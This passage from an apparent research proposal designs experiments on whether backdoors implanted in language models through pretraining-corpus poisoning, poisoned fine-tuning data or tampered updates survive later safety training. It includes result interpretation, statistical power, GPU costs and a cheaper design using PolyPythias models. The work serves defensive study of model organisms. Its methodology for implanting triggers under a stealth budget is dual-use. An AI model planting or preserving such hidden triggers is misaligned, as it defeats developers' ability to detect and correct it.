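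If a whole group misses the target, the experimenters should choose a new dose and train the group again, and report the failed attempt.

### What each result would justify

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One method lasts longer at both times | The channel affects persistence in this model | Whether the same holds for harmful behaviours |
| Early and late implants differ, but the methods do not | Timing explains most of the natural difference | Whether learning rate or data format is behind it |
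| The methods differ at only one time | There is no general ranking of channels | Which feature of that stage matters |
| All differences are small, with narrow confidence intervals | Fine-tuned backdoors are reasonable stand-ins for the others under these conditions | Larger models and longer safety training |
| All differences are small, with wide confidence intervals | Nothing about the ranking | Everything, until there are more runs |
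| Every implant survives, or every one disappears | The safety training was too weak or too strong for this test | The ranking of channels |
| One method cannot reach the target strength within the stealth budget | That attack is harder to carry out unnoticed | How long a successful version would last |
| Sham controls also start switching to German | Something is wrong with the training or the test | The ranking of channels |

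The fourth result is the most reassuring for developers and one of the hardest to establish. If two groups are equal and the standard deviation is 15 points, showing that they are within 20 points of each other takes about 12 runs per group, and showing that they are within 10 points takes about 48. The proposed experiment could therefore rule out a large difference between two channels but probably not a moderate one.

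The methods could also rank differently in the natural-timing comparison than in the equal-timing one. Corpus poisoning might do worst at its usual time because so much clean training follows it, yet do as well as tampering when both backdoors are inserted early. A developer assessing real attacks would care more about the natural-timing ranking. A researcher deciding whether fine-tuned model organisms can represent other backdoors would care about both, because the difference between them shows how much of any mismatch a change in timing could fix.

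### Cost

Hu and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 3.7 days with eight H200 processors, or about 30 GPU-days. At that rate, pretraining on 20 billion tokens would take roughly six GPU-days. Hu and colleagues' three later training stages took about three GPU-days in total. The clean control and the late groups in each block can share one clean pretraining run, which reduces the total from 96 pretraining runs to 60.

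| Stage | Runs | Approximate GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 60 | 355 |
| Chat fine-tuning and safety training | 96 | 295 |
| Pilot with four doses and three runs per dose for each method and time | 48 | 220 |
| Total | | 870 |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $63,000, not counting staff, testing or repeated calibration. A university group with a good grant could afford it.

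The pilot could use fewer models if each contained several triggers at different doses. This applies the main idea of Bordt and Pawelczyk, who ran ten experiments within a single pretraining run, changing 1.8% of the data in total, and found that the experiments hardly affected one another. The main experiment would still need as many models, because backdoors in the same model share its training run and are not independent. They might also interfere with each other, as Huang and colleagues found when a second backdoor erased the first.

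### What matching gives up

Matching removes any advantage a channel has in producing stronger backdoors, and that advantage might matter more in practice than how quickly equally strong backdoors fade. The pilots also give the experimenters feedback that a real corpus poisoner would lack.

The safety training is short and simple compared with a commercial developer's. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now follow the main part of pretraining with a "midtraining" phase, which gives more weight to high-quality data, and that the effect of this phase on poison is unknown. Safety training does not oppose language switching, so a second round with a behaviour it does oppose would show whether the ranking changes.

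Starting every model from one checkpoint saves money, but the results may not hold for other checkpoints. Training each block from its own random starting weights would remove this limit at about five times the pretraining cost. The data are available, since *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a public sample of 150 billion pretraining tokens meant for researchers with less computing power.

### A cheaper version with two arms

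A smaller experiment could leave out pretraining and compare poisoned fine-tuning data with tampered fine-tuning updates. Both backdoors would enter at the same stage, so timing could not explain a difference between them.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide good starting models. They trained small versions of Pythia from different random seeds, giving ten models at each of five sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. The experimenters could make four copies of each of the ten largest models, one for each method and one for each method's sham control. These 40 models would need only fine-tuning, and the results would not depend on a single pretraining run.

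Ten pairs would give 80% power to detect a difference of about 15 points if results within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, or about 21 points if they were uncorrelated. Two of the ten models had sudden jumps in loss during pretraining and unusual accuracy at the end. The experimenters should decide in advance how to treat these two models and report the results with and without them.

A clear difference would show that the channel can matter even when timing is equal, and would justify running the full design. If there were no clear difference, corpus poisoning would remain untested. A team more interested in timing could use the same models to compare placing the same crafted documents early and late in pretraining, since van der Wal and colleagues released 154 checkpoints from each run.
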